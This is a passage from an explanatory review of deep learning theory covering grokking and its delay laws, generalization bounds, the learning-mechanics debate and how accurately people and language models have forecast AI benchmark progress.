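They had also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy after ungrokking. This was the riskiest of the four predictions, because weight decay drives grokking in the theory, so one might expect more of it to protect generalization. In modular addition, the curves for different strengths nearly coincided, and on most of the other tasks the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

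Finally, a network trained close to the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly, which the researchers call "semi-grokking". They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in this state, one of which settled at a test accuracy of 83%.

Semi-grokking is weaker evidence than the other three results because the theory allowed it without implying it. Training might equally have left only one of the two circuits in use, and Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory didn't determine which would happen. They also suspect that many of the 6 runs would have generalised fully with more training. In another run with 1,532 examples, accuracy stayed at about 55% for 10 million passes through the data and then rose to 100%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a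 review of research on how networks work internally, credits the theory with having predicted both ungrokking and semi-grokking, which slightly overstates its success with semi-grokking.

All four predictions are novel, but none is numerical. The theory implies that a critical dataset size exists but gives no way to calculate it, so Varma and colleagues had to estimate it from experiments. Their estimate also varied with the network's starting weights. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. They therefore call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept".

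Grokking without weight decay is a bigger problem for the theory, which relies on weight decay to favour the more efficient circuit. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without some form of regularization, but the network in the original division run did. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may weakly favour efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why grokking is slower but still possible without weight decay. They did not test this, so for now it is an after-the-fact explanation.

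They are also cautious about extending the argument to larger models. It depends on circuits falling into two clusters with nothing in between, which is plausible for modular addition. But a language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these probably differ widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

### Why delay should depend on learning rate and weight decay

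The competition argument gives the direction of the change but not its timing. A simple calculation gives a formula for the delay. With weight decay of strength λ and learning rate η, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters θ to

$$\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Once the network has memorised its data, the gradient is small and the first term does most of the work. The squared norm V is then multiplied by (1 − ηλ)², or about 1 − 2ηλ, at each step. After t steps it is

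$$V_t\approx V_{\text{mem}}\,e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$$

where V_mem is its value when the network finished memorising. If generalization begins when V falls to some threshold V*, solving for t gives

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{1}{2\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_*}$$

Doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay should therefore halve the delay.

In March 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues published a law of this kind in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and compared it with 293 training runs. Delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect fit) and to learning rate (R² = 0.92). The law also rules out a delay when memorising needs a smaller norm than generalising. On sparse parity, a task where the norm ended higher than it was at memorisation, none of the 15 runs showed a delay. Forecasts made with the law at the moment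 of memorisation had an average error of 34.6% across 60 runs.

The group's next paper, *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), examined AdamW, the version of Adam that researchers normally use in grokking experiments. In one-layer transformers the squared norm did shrink exponentially, but the rate was only 0.24 times the 2ηλ that the simple theory gives. The likely reason is that AdamW rescales its gradient steps, so they don't become small after memorisation as the derivation assumes. (The March paper gave an AdamW rate of 1.41ηλ under a different convention, so the two constants are not directly comparable.)

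To correct for this, the researchers put a constant κ into the formula:

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{1}{2\kappa\,\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_*}$$

The correction roughly quadruples the calculated delay in the calibration setting, where V_mem was about 11,900 and V* was 2,501. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the simple theory gives a delay of about 780 steps. Including the κ measured in that setting, 0.252, raises the delay to about 3,100 steps.

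| Part of the formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Inverse dependence on ηλ | Derived for plain gradient descent with small gradients |
| Logarithm of the norm ratio | Derived, if generalization begins at a fixed norm |
| Existence of a threshold norm | Assumed, then checked in experiments |
| V*, the threshold | Calibrated on one setting |
| κ, the rate constant | Measured; nobody has derived it from AdamW's settings |
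| V_mem | Measured in each run once memorisation is complete |

A forecaster therefore can't use the formula before training starts. Other types of network also need their own constants, which were 0.21 for a simpler network without attention, and 0.37 and 0.175 for two versions of a two-layer transformer. There is also a gap between the derivation and the test. The derivation applies to plain gradient descent, which never learned its training data in 20,000 steps at the calibration setting.

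### How accurate the delay forecasts were

Truong and colleagues fixed both constants from one setting, then predicted the delay in 26 other runs with different learning rates and weight decays. The longest delay was 41 times the shortest, and the average error was 17.7%. Repeated runs with identical settings differed by about 20%, so the predictions could not have been much more accurate. The average error rose to 23.3% when they added other types of network and other moduli. At modulus 53, it was 67%.

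This was a backtest, and a forecaster might have done almost as well by simply measuring the delay once and assuming that it changes in inverse proportion to ηλ. The ratio of V* to V_mem varied by only about 14% within the one-layer transformers, so its logarithm was nearly constant and most of the forecasting power must have come from ηλ.

The evidence for the logarithm is also mixed. In the March experiments, delay and the log of the norm ratio had a correlation of 0.91. In the later paper, a direct fit of delay to the log ratio found almost no relationship (R² = 0.08), though that fit used the final norm instead of the threshold. The same kind of fit supported the inverse dependence on learning rate, with an exponent of 1.02 where the theory gives 1. For weight decay, the exponent was 1.26 ± 0.21.

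The parameters must change direction as well as shrink in norm, because multiplying them all by the same factor hardly changes which answer gets the highest score. Truong and colleagues calibrated a formula for the required angle on modulus 89, used it to predict 47.2 degrees for modulus 97, and measured 47.8. The prediction was very close, but the angle averaged 52.8 degrees across 12 settings, with a typical spread of 7.9, so guessing the average would have missed by only 5 degrees.

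When they froze the norm or switched off weight decay after memorisation, none of 6 networks grokked, compared with 3 out of 3 under normal training. They took this as proof that the norm has to fall. A month later, in June, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, reported experiments that point to a different reading. They held the norm at a chosen level throughout training and found that networks grokked at whatever level they chose, but took much longer at higher ones. In networks without attention, the time to grok grew as

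$$e^{7.5\rho}$$

where ρ is the held norm divided by the norm at which grokking normally happens. Holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubles the time. The networks in the earlier freezing experiment may simply have run out of time.

The threshold V* is therefore better understood as the norm a network typically has when it groks than as a requirement for grokking. The exponent of 7.5 was itself fitted, on four moduli, and it was about 15 in a transformer without normalization. Adding normalization altered the effect because the size of the weights then no longer determined the size of the output.

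*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives more of the formula. In a solvable model, its predicted grokking time was within 2.2% of the measured time for all 36 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and momentum, with no fitted constants. With strong momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, the slow phase was about 21 times faster when weight decay entered as a penalty in the loss than when it shrank the parameters directly. But agreement this close mostly confirms that the mathematics describes the solvable model, and a transformer on a real task is much more complicated.

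*A Stochastic-Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (Luo, Gagné and colleagues, 2026) starts from Adam's equations and finds the same leading term, 1/(ηλ) times the log of a ratio of norms, plus corrections that matter more when weight decay is weak or batches are small. Measurements on permutations and on addition modulo 127 followed the predicted shapes, but the constants depend on the task and again have to come from experiment.

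### Which model sizes grok

Small networks often generalise without delay. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) tried to predict the size at which the delay first appears. Their argument also involves a competition between memorising and generalising, but over speed rather than efficiency. A network that learns the general rule before it has had time to memorise shows no delay, while one that memorises first groks.

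To measure memorising speed separately, they trained each network on random labels that contained as much information as the real training set. They measured generalising speed on division modulo a prime p, training on half the table. They then looked for the model size at which memorising and generalising took equally long, and compared it with the smallest size at which all ten runs showed a delay.

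Storage capacity alone doesn't explain where the delay begins. Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so a network would need roughly 55,000 parameters to memorise the training set for p = 113. Networks with more than enough capacity still generalised immediately, even though they could have memorised the set, but memorising was slower than generalising.

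Across ten primes, the sizes at which the two times crossed were in almost the same order as the observed starting points, with a rank correlation of 0.988, but they were typically 48% too high as forecasts of the actual size. This gap changed with the training settings, so a forecaster would need a separate correction for each new setting. Finding the crossing point also requires training networks on the task itself, which makes this comparison closer to an explanation than to a forecast.

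The extrapolation to larger primes was a harder test. Song and Ye fitted formulas for both times to primes from 97 to 139:

$$T_{\text{gen}}=A\,p^{a}\,P^{-b},\qquad T_{\text{mem}}=B\,e^{\gamma f}$$

P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's capacity that the training data would fill. The fitted value of a was −0.45, so generalising gets faster as the prime p grows. Memorising gets slower because there is more to store. According to the formulas, the two curves should stop crossing at p = 167.89 (95% interval 149 to 193), and beyond that no network of any size should grok consistently.

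The experiments confirmed the trend but not the exact boundary. The range of sizes that grokked consistently got narrower as p increased. Song and Ye found five cases of grokking beyond the predicted limit, at primes 173, 181 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The last case falls just inside the interval. This is a respectable result, since the law predicted a disappearance that was absent from the data used to fit it. However, the extrapolation was short, since the training set at p = 193 is less than twice the size of the one at p = 139. Song and Ye could also test only a sample of model sizes.

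### What rival explanations predicted

Varma and colleagues wrote that no other explanation they knew of had made and confirmed such surprising predictions. The closest competitor is *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), which came out about a year earlier. It proposes that training loss is low for any sufficiently large parameter norm, but test loss is low only within a middle range of norms. A network that starts with too large a norm therefore fits its training data quickly but generalises only when weight decay has brought the norm down.

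The account implies that researchers should be able to switch grokking on and off. Liu and colleagues used it to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. These successful, theory-guided interventions deserve credit, but they concern where a known behaviour appears, whereas nobody had described ungrokking before it was predicted.

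Varma and colleagues consider the *Omnigrok* results compatible with their own theory, because a large starting weight norm is one way to make the generalising circuit emerge slowly. Some later findings are hard for either theory to explain. In their June paper, Truong and colleagues cite reports of grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the norm was increasing. They conclude that the norm controls when grokking happens only in networks where it sets the scale of the output.

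Another proposal attributes grokking to "slingshots", sudden instabilities that adaptive optimizers such as Adam can produce late in training. It can explain grokking without weight decay, but most of Varma and colleagues' networks grokked with no slingshots. In 2023 Pascal Notsawo and colleagues used oscillations early in training to predict whether a network would grok later, but they did not predict how long it would take.

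Grokking also occurs in models that have no circuits in the usual sense. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. They also induced it on algorithmic datasets by adding inputs that carried only spurious information. They suggest that grokking may occur in any model whose training trades off error against complexity. This explanation resembles the competition argument, with complexity in place of parameter norm, but it doesn't require a network to build a new mechanism.

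The delay laws can't show which account of grokking is right. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) points out that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) arises both in models whose internal features never change and in networks that learn new ones. A forecaster can use the law without knowing which is happening. In that paper, telling them apart required measuring how the network's kernel changed during training and intervening on the direction of its parameters.

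## Generalization bounds and the dispute over what theory can predict

Double descent and grokking are both puzzling because a network large enough to memorise its training data often does well on new data anyway. Theorists had long tried to guarantee good performance on new data with generalization bounds, which limit how far a model's test error can exceed its training error. These worst-case bounds hold with a probability chosen in advance, as long as the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

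For large networks, the classical upper bounds on test error exceed 100%. Partly for this reason, many theorists now try to predict typical behaviour instead. Critics doubt that such predictions can cover what matters most.

### Why classical bounds exceed 100%

Take a single network, fixed before anyone sees the data, and test it on n examples. The chance that its error on those examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). But training chooses a network after looking at the data, so a guarantee has to cover every network that training might have chosen. If there are H of them, the chance that at least one looks too good by more than ε is at most H times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

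$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln H+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

A network with P parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2^(32P) possible settings, so ln H is about 22.2P. With 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the square root in the bound is about 19. Even if the network makes no training errors, the bound on its test error is about 1,900%. The bound would fall to 100% with about 4,500 parameters and to 10% with about 45.

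Theorists usually replace the count of networks with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way. This doesn't help much, because the VC dimension is typically at least as large as the number of parameters, as Dziugaite and Roy (2017) point out in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. On MNIST, a first hidden layer of 72 units is enough to make such a bound useless.

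By 2016 theorists hoped to rescue the approach by finding another sense in which trained networks are simple, such as having small weights. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), describes the mood then as cautious optimism. A simple experiment later made that hope much harder to sustain.

### Networks that learn random labels

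Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with labels chosen at random. Random labels have no relationship to the images, so a network can only memorise them. The table gives results for training without weight decay or random cropping.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
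|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

The networks memorised the random labels with the same training settings and only somewhat more time. They could also fit images made of random pixels. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

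*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this counts against the classical account. If training effectively restricted a network to a simple class of functions, the gap between training and test error would be small whatever the labels were. A network trained on random labels would then do badly on its training data too, but in fact it fit that data almost perfectly.

The experiment also rules out tight bounds that depend only on the type of network and the training method. The Inception network's gap was 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Such a bound gives the same figure in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points to be correct, which is too loose to guarantee the 14-point gap.

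This applies to Rademacher complexity, a standard alternative to the VC dimension, which measures how well a class of networks can match random labels:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_h\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\right]$$

Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and h ranges over the networks in the class. If nearly every set of labels can be matched by some network in the class, the value is close to its maximum of 1 and the bound is trivial. Bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training depends on any single example, fail for a related reason, because this measure is the same whatever the labels are.

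Explicit regularization doesn't resolve the puzzle either. Removing weight decay and random cropping lowered the Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.1% to 85.8%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. Only AlexNet failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

This argument need not apply to a bound that depends on the data or the particular trained network. But in 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed that several such bounds increase as training data are added, even though the real error falls. They also constructed examples in which training reliably finds networks with low error, yet any error bound that covers all the networks training is likely to find must be close to 100%.

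### Bounds that fall below 100%

Dziugaite and Roy got useful numbers from PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to a cloud of networks instead of a single one. The method needs a probability distribution P over parameters, chosen without looking at the data, and a second distribution Q centred near the trained network. In its simpler form, the bound on the average error of networks drawn from Q is

$$e(Q)\le\hat e(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

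where ê(Q) is their average training error. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P and replaces ln H. If many networks around the trained one work almost equally well, Q can be broad, which keeps this distance small.

For a network with half a million 32-bit parameters, ln H would be about 11 million. Suppose KL(Q‖P) is only 5,000, there are 55,000 examples, the training error is 3% and δ is 0.05. The formula then gives a bound of 24%, and a sharper version of the same theorem gives 16%.

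Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to search for the Q with the lowest bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on error ranged from 16% to 22% for networks of different shapes, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. But a bound calculated from held-out test images was about 3%. The theoretical bounds also applied to networks whose weights are redrawn at random each time they are used, not to the original trained networks.

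The PAC-Bayes bound predicts performance on new data much less accurately than a test on held-out data does, but it is useful as an explanation. It proves that good performance on new data follows when many networks with weights similar to the trained network's also work well, and it correctly gives no useful guarantee for a network trained on random labels.

Later bounds are tighter but still loose on harder tasks. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks so they could be described in fewer bits, and obtained bounds of about 58% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on ImageNet. Using part of the training data to choose P lowers the CIFAR-10 bound to about 17%, but that bound explains less because the network has done much of its learning before the bound applies.

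Lotfi and colleagues extended the approach to language models in 2023. For a compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they proved that next-token loss is at most about 8.4 and the error rate at most 96.4%. Random guessing would give a loss of 10.8, and an ordinary model of that size reaches about 3. In 2024 they obtained useful bounds for compressed versions of much larger models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In 2025 Marc Finzi and colleagues derived a bound on the generalization gap that shrinks as models and data grow together in the proportions Chinchilla suggests.

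This at least gets the direction right. But language models see most of their training text only once, so their training loss is already close to their test loss. A developer needs to predict the loss itself, and fitted laws do that to within about 1%.

### Measures that rank networks

A bound that is far too high could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied seven settings, including width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, and stopped training each network when it reached the same training loss. They checked how well more than 40 complexity measures ranked the networks by the gap between training and test accuracy.

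Measures of sharpness, including some taken from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall. Sharpness is how quickly performance on the training data worsens when the parameters are disturbed. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly. One of them, the product of the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch a signal, tended to rank the networks backwards.

A good average can hide consistent failures, though. A measure might move in the right direction whenever the learning rate changes but in the wrong direction whenever the width changes. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test in 2020. They compared networks that differed in one setting and checked whether the measure and the generalization gap moved in the same direction. They repeated this under many conditions and scored each of 24 measures by its worst result, and none scored better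 than chance.

Even the successful measures require a trained network, and by then a forecaster can get the answer more easily from a test set. The worst-case score is a very demanding standard, and few of the fitted laws for benchmark scores would pass an equivalent test. But it is fair for a measure that is supposed to explain why networks generalise, because a real cause should still have its effect when the network's width changes.

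### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues propose to stop looking for guarantees and predict what usually happens. Their learning mechanics would describe training in terms of a few averages over many parameters and examples, as physics describes a gas by its pressure and temperature. They say it should be judged by whether its numbers agree with simple, repeatable experiments. Their evidence that such a theory is emerging comes in five parts:

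1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks and kernel methods.
2. Letting width or depth grow without bound produces simple rules that also work in real networks.
3. Simple equations describe some large-scale quantities, as scaling laws do for loss.
4. Theorists can work out the effects of some hyperparameters separately, as μP does for width and learning rate.
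5. Very different networks often behave alike. Image generators with different designs, for instance, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

One of their examples concerns sharpness, here defined as the largest curvature of the loss. Along a direction with curvature s, the loss is roughly ½sx², where x is the distance from the lowest point. A step of gradient descent changes x to

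$$x_{\text{new}}=(1-\eta s)\,x$$

If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that, when each step uses the whole dataset, sharpness rises to about 2/η and stays there without training breaking down. With a learning rate of 0.02, for example, it settles near 100. Theorists explained this only after the discovery, but have since derived equations that closely predict how the parameters move during this phase.

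Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the main solvable models leave out either nonlinearity in the data or nonlinearity in the parameters, and that no unified theory covers both. They regard predicting scaling exponents in realistic settings as a decisive test, and no theory does this reliably. They also concede that most large-scale quantities don't seem to follow any simple law, and that whether two networks look alike inside depends on how researchers compare them.

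They also state a belief they call the discretization hypothesis, that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather model's grid approximates continuous air. Making the network smaller saves computation but typically makes it perform worse. Experiments could refute the hypothesis by showing that being finite brings a general benefit that researchers can't get any other way.

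Alongside the paper, Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, released an interview in which Jamie Simon called the classical theory beautiful and mathematically correct. But the theory was developed before modern deep learning, and Simon thinks nobody can avoid studying the messy details of training. Simon doesn't expect a complete theory of why networks generalise for some time, but hopes that separate areas of understanding will join up over the next decade or so.

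### What the critics doubt

*Quick paper review*, posted on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, finds a stronger case for some theory than for a broad or useful one. It argues that learning mechanics has mostly been used to explain known results. The review accepts μP as an exception, but notes that researchers could have found the same rules by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers had also told the reviewer that these theories were of little use for language models. In the interview, Simon instead says that developers used μP a lot in the period of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and that its ideas are now part of how people scale up models.

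The criticism about known results is a little too harsh. The limit on trainable depth, the effect of dropout on that limit and the transfer of learning rates were all new predictions, and experiments confirmed them. μP's main rule can be derived with a short calculation, but a simple derivation doesn't make a prediction less successful.

The reviewer's point about scope is harder to answer. Learning mechanics isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, so it can't be used to audit that network. Someone who wants to know whether a model deceives its users would learn almost nothing from an exact forecast of its average loss. In a comment on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, the same reviewer complained that the field had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting".

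That comment came from an exchange about how to judge a young science. Another commenter compared today's theory to physics before the Second World War, which could not fully explain the sun but had tools that later led to much better theories. The reviewer replied that physicists already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy. Deep learning has scaling laws and some useful limits, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. After more reading and discussion, the reviewer became slightly more positive, particularly about the work on very wide networks.

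Others think theorists are studying the wrong object. One commenter on the review argued that if such sophisticated theory explains so little about leading models, the important structure is probably in the data. The reviewer replied that learning also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any dataset. Simon and colleagues want a theory of both the data and the learner, and they list the lack of a good description of natural data among their main open problems. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory uses the wrong assumptions, limits and measures. It favours building on singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of the loss affects what a network learns. Simon and colleagues think that programme has the same goal as theirs but uses different tools.

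In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar argue that there is little evidence that double descent, grokking and similar curiosities occur in real applications. They advise against devising a separate explanation for each one, but see value in using them to test broader theories. By that standard, the prediction of ungrokking is valuable if the competition argument also works for other kinds of training. The fifth line of evidence from Simon and colleagues partly answers the criticism, since behaviour that recurs across many kinds of network is a better target for theory than an oddity of one small experiment.

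### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues argue that researchers need to study AI at several levels, in reply to the objection that their theory, learning mechanics, is too low-level to describe a model's behavior. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They accept that their theory is the furthest from psychology and can't answer questions about meaning on its own.

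They think a mathematical theory could still help interpretability researchers, who mostly rely on qualitative evidence and human judgement. These researchers often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity, or that a mechanism occupies only a small part of the network. A theory might show when such assumptions hold. It might also help with oversight and regulation, because a technology is difficult to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly. The paper offers no case so far in which the theory predicted a safety-relevant behaviour.

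The best example of cooperation so far comes from modular arithmetic. Interpretability researchers found that networks solve it with waves, and Daniel Kunin, Simon and others later proved, within a simplified account of training, why those waves should appear. Kunin now wants to study artificial language tasks whose correct solution is known, and eventually tasks where nobody knows what the network will learn. Kunin said in the interview that the result might be a second, more interpretable algorithm that reaches the same solution when run on the same data, rather than a prediction in advance.

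## Forecasts by expert and machine judgement

Nobody can yet use deep learning theory to predict how well next year's models will do on a maths test, but people forecast such results anyway by looking at past results, thinking about what might change and settling on a number. Any formal method has to beat this kind of judgement, since a method that does no better than an informed guess adds nothing to a forecast.

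Human forecasts of benchmark scores have missed by less than a point to more than 60 points, mostly because forecasters expected too little progress. Language models now predict the rest of a training curve about as well as the best curve-fitting method when the curve is smooth, and better when it is noisy.

### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind submitted probability distributions and competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each question.

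In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH had been 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on images altered to fool a classifier.

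The MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, but that explains only part of the miss. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote afterwards that the actual MATH score, 50.3%, would very probably have been above the 95th percentile of a forecast made without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without the limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be higher than 50.3% even by 2026.

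"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that large gains would need better algorithms. Google's Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH, combined a larger model with much more mathematical training text, step-by-step answers and a majority vote over many attempts. A forecaster who extrapolated from model size alone would have accounted for the larger model but not the other three changes.

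Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. A point forecast for a single date is therefore a noisy test when progress comes in jumps. The forecast's narrow range was the clearer mistake, because few people had yet tried to do well on MATH and there was little evidence about how hard it was.

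Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 came from a one-hour exercise with a research group in July 2022. The median forecasts were 73% for MATH and 82% for MMLU, and the actual scores were 69.6% and 86.4%. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places these results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts. The reasoning behind the forecasts was also mostly right, though it did not account for newer models training on more data. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

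Steinhardt ranked his group's own forecast and that of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about equal at the top. AI experts in a separate tournament came next, then that tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record on general questions), and Hypermind came last. The ranking rests on only two benchmarks. The tournament had asked only about later years, so the positions of its two groups depend on a comparison with newer Metaculus forecasts. Progress on the MATH benchmark continued to exceed the original forecasts. Hypermind's 2021 median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, but by early 2025 a model had scored 97% on a 500-problem subset.

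### Forecasts since 2025

The forecasts in the next large survey were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who forecast what the best scores would be at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
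| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which was added several weeks after the survey opened. On SWE-Bench Verified, the median forecast missed by 7 points, only slightly better than the 9-point miss from guessing no change. On the other four benchmarks, the forecasters did far better than a guess of no change. They did worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

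For SWE-Bench Verified, a forecast from a fitted trend had the same error as the survey forecast. Pimpale and colleagues' trend-based forecast was 87%, close to the survey's median of 88% for a date one month earlier.

These respondents expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030. Most other groups underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, and company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks someone who assumed that the leaders' six-month predictions would take 6 to 18 months to come true would have done well.

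In August 2025 Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most other forecasts from the same panel. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be 80% reliable at tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April.

The largest forecasting error was about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents found a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

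Todd blames two errors for the forecasts that underestimated progress. The first was placing many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, in case the faster pace didn't last. The second was thinking in percentage points. If scores are doubling, the same step that takes them from 2% to 4% takes them from 10% to 20%, so someone who adds two points to 10% and expects 12% will be far too low.

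A few forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted a rapid acceleration. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

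Todd's ranking is good evidence that most people were too cautious in this period, but weaker evidence about who forecasts best in general. The questions were not independent, because the same advances raised scores on many benchmarks at once. Fast progress favours the most optimistic forecasters, and a slowdown might have reversed the order.

### Which of two ideas will work better

Benchmark forecasts depend on how much money and effort companies will put in, as well as on how learning works. Asking forecasters to compare two methods removes much of the uncertainty about money and effort. Researchers have asked experts and language models to predict misbehaviour after fine-tuning as well as performance, but predictions of performance are easier to score.

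In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. Each pair came from one paper that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. The researchers used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the knowledge cut-off of GPT-4.1, the language model they used.

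Their system first searched for earlier papers on related methods and summarised them. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the outcomes of the training pairs then predicted the winner. They compared the system with 25 specialists in language processing, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

| Forecaster | Test pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 45 | 48.9% |
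| Best specialist on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuned system, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

In their own field, the specialists' majority did no better than chance, getting 22 of 45 pairs right. The 60% figure overstates the specialists' accuracy, because the researchers picked the best specialist on each topic after seeing the scores. The system got 29 pairs right, but the sample is small, and the system's score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

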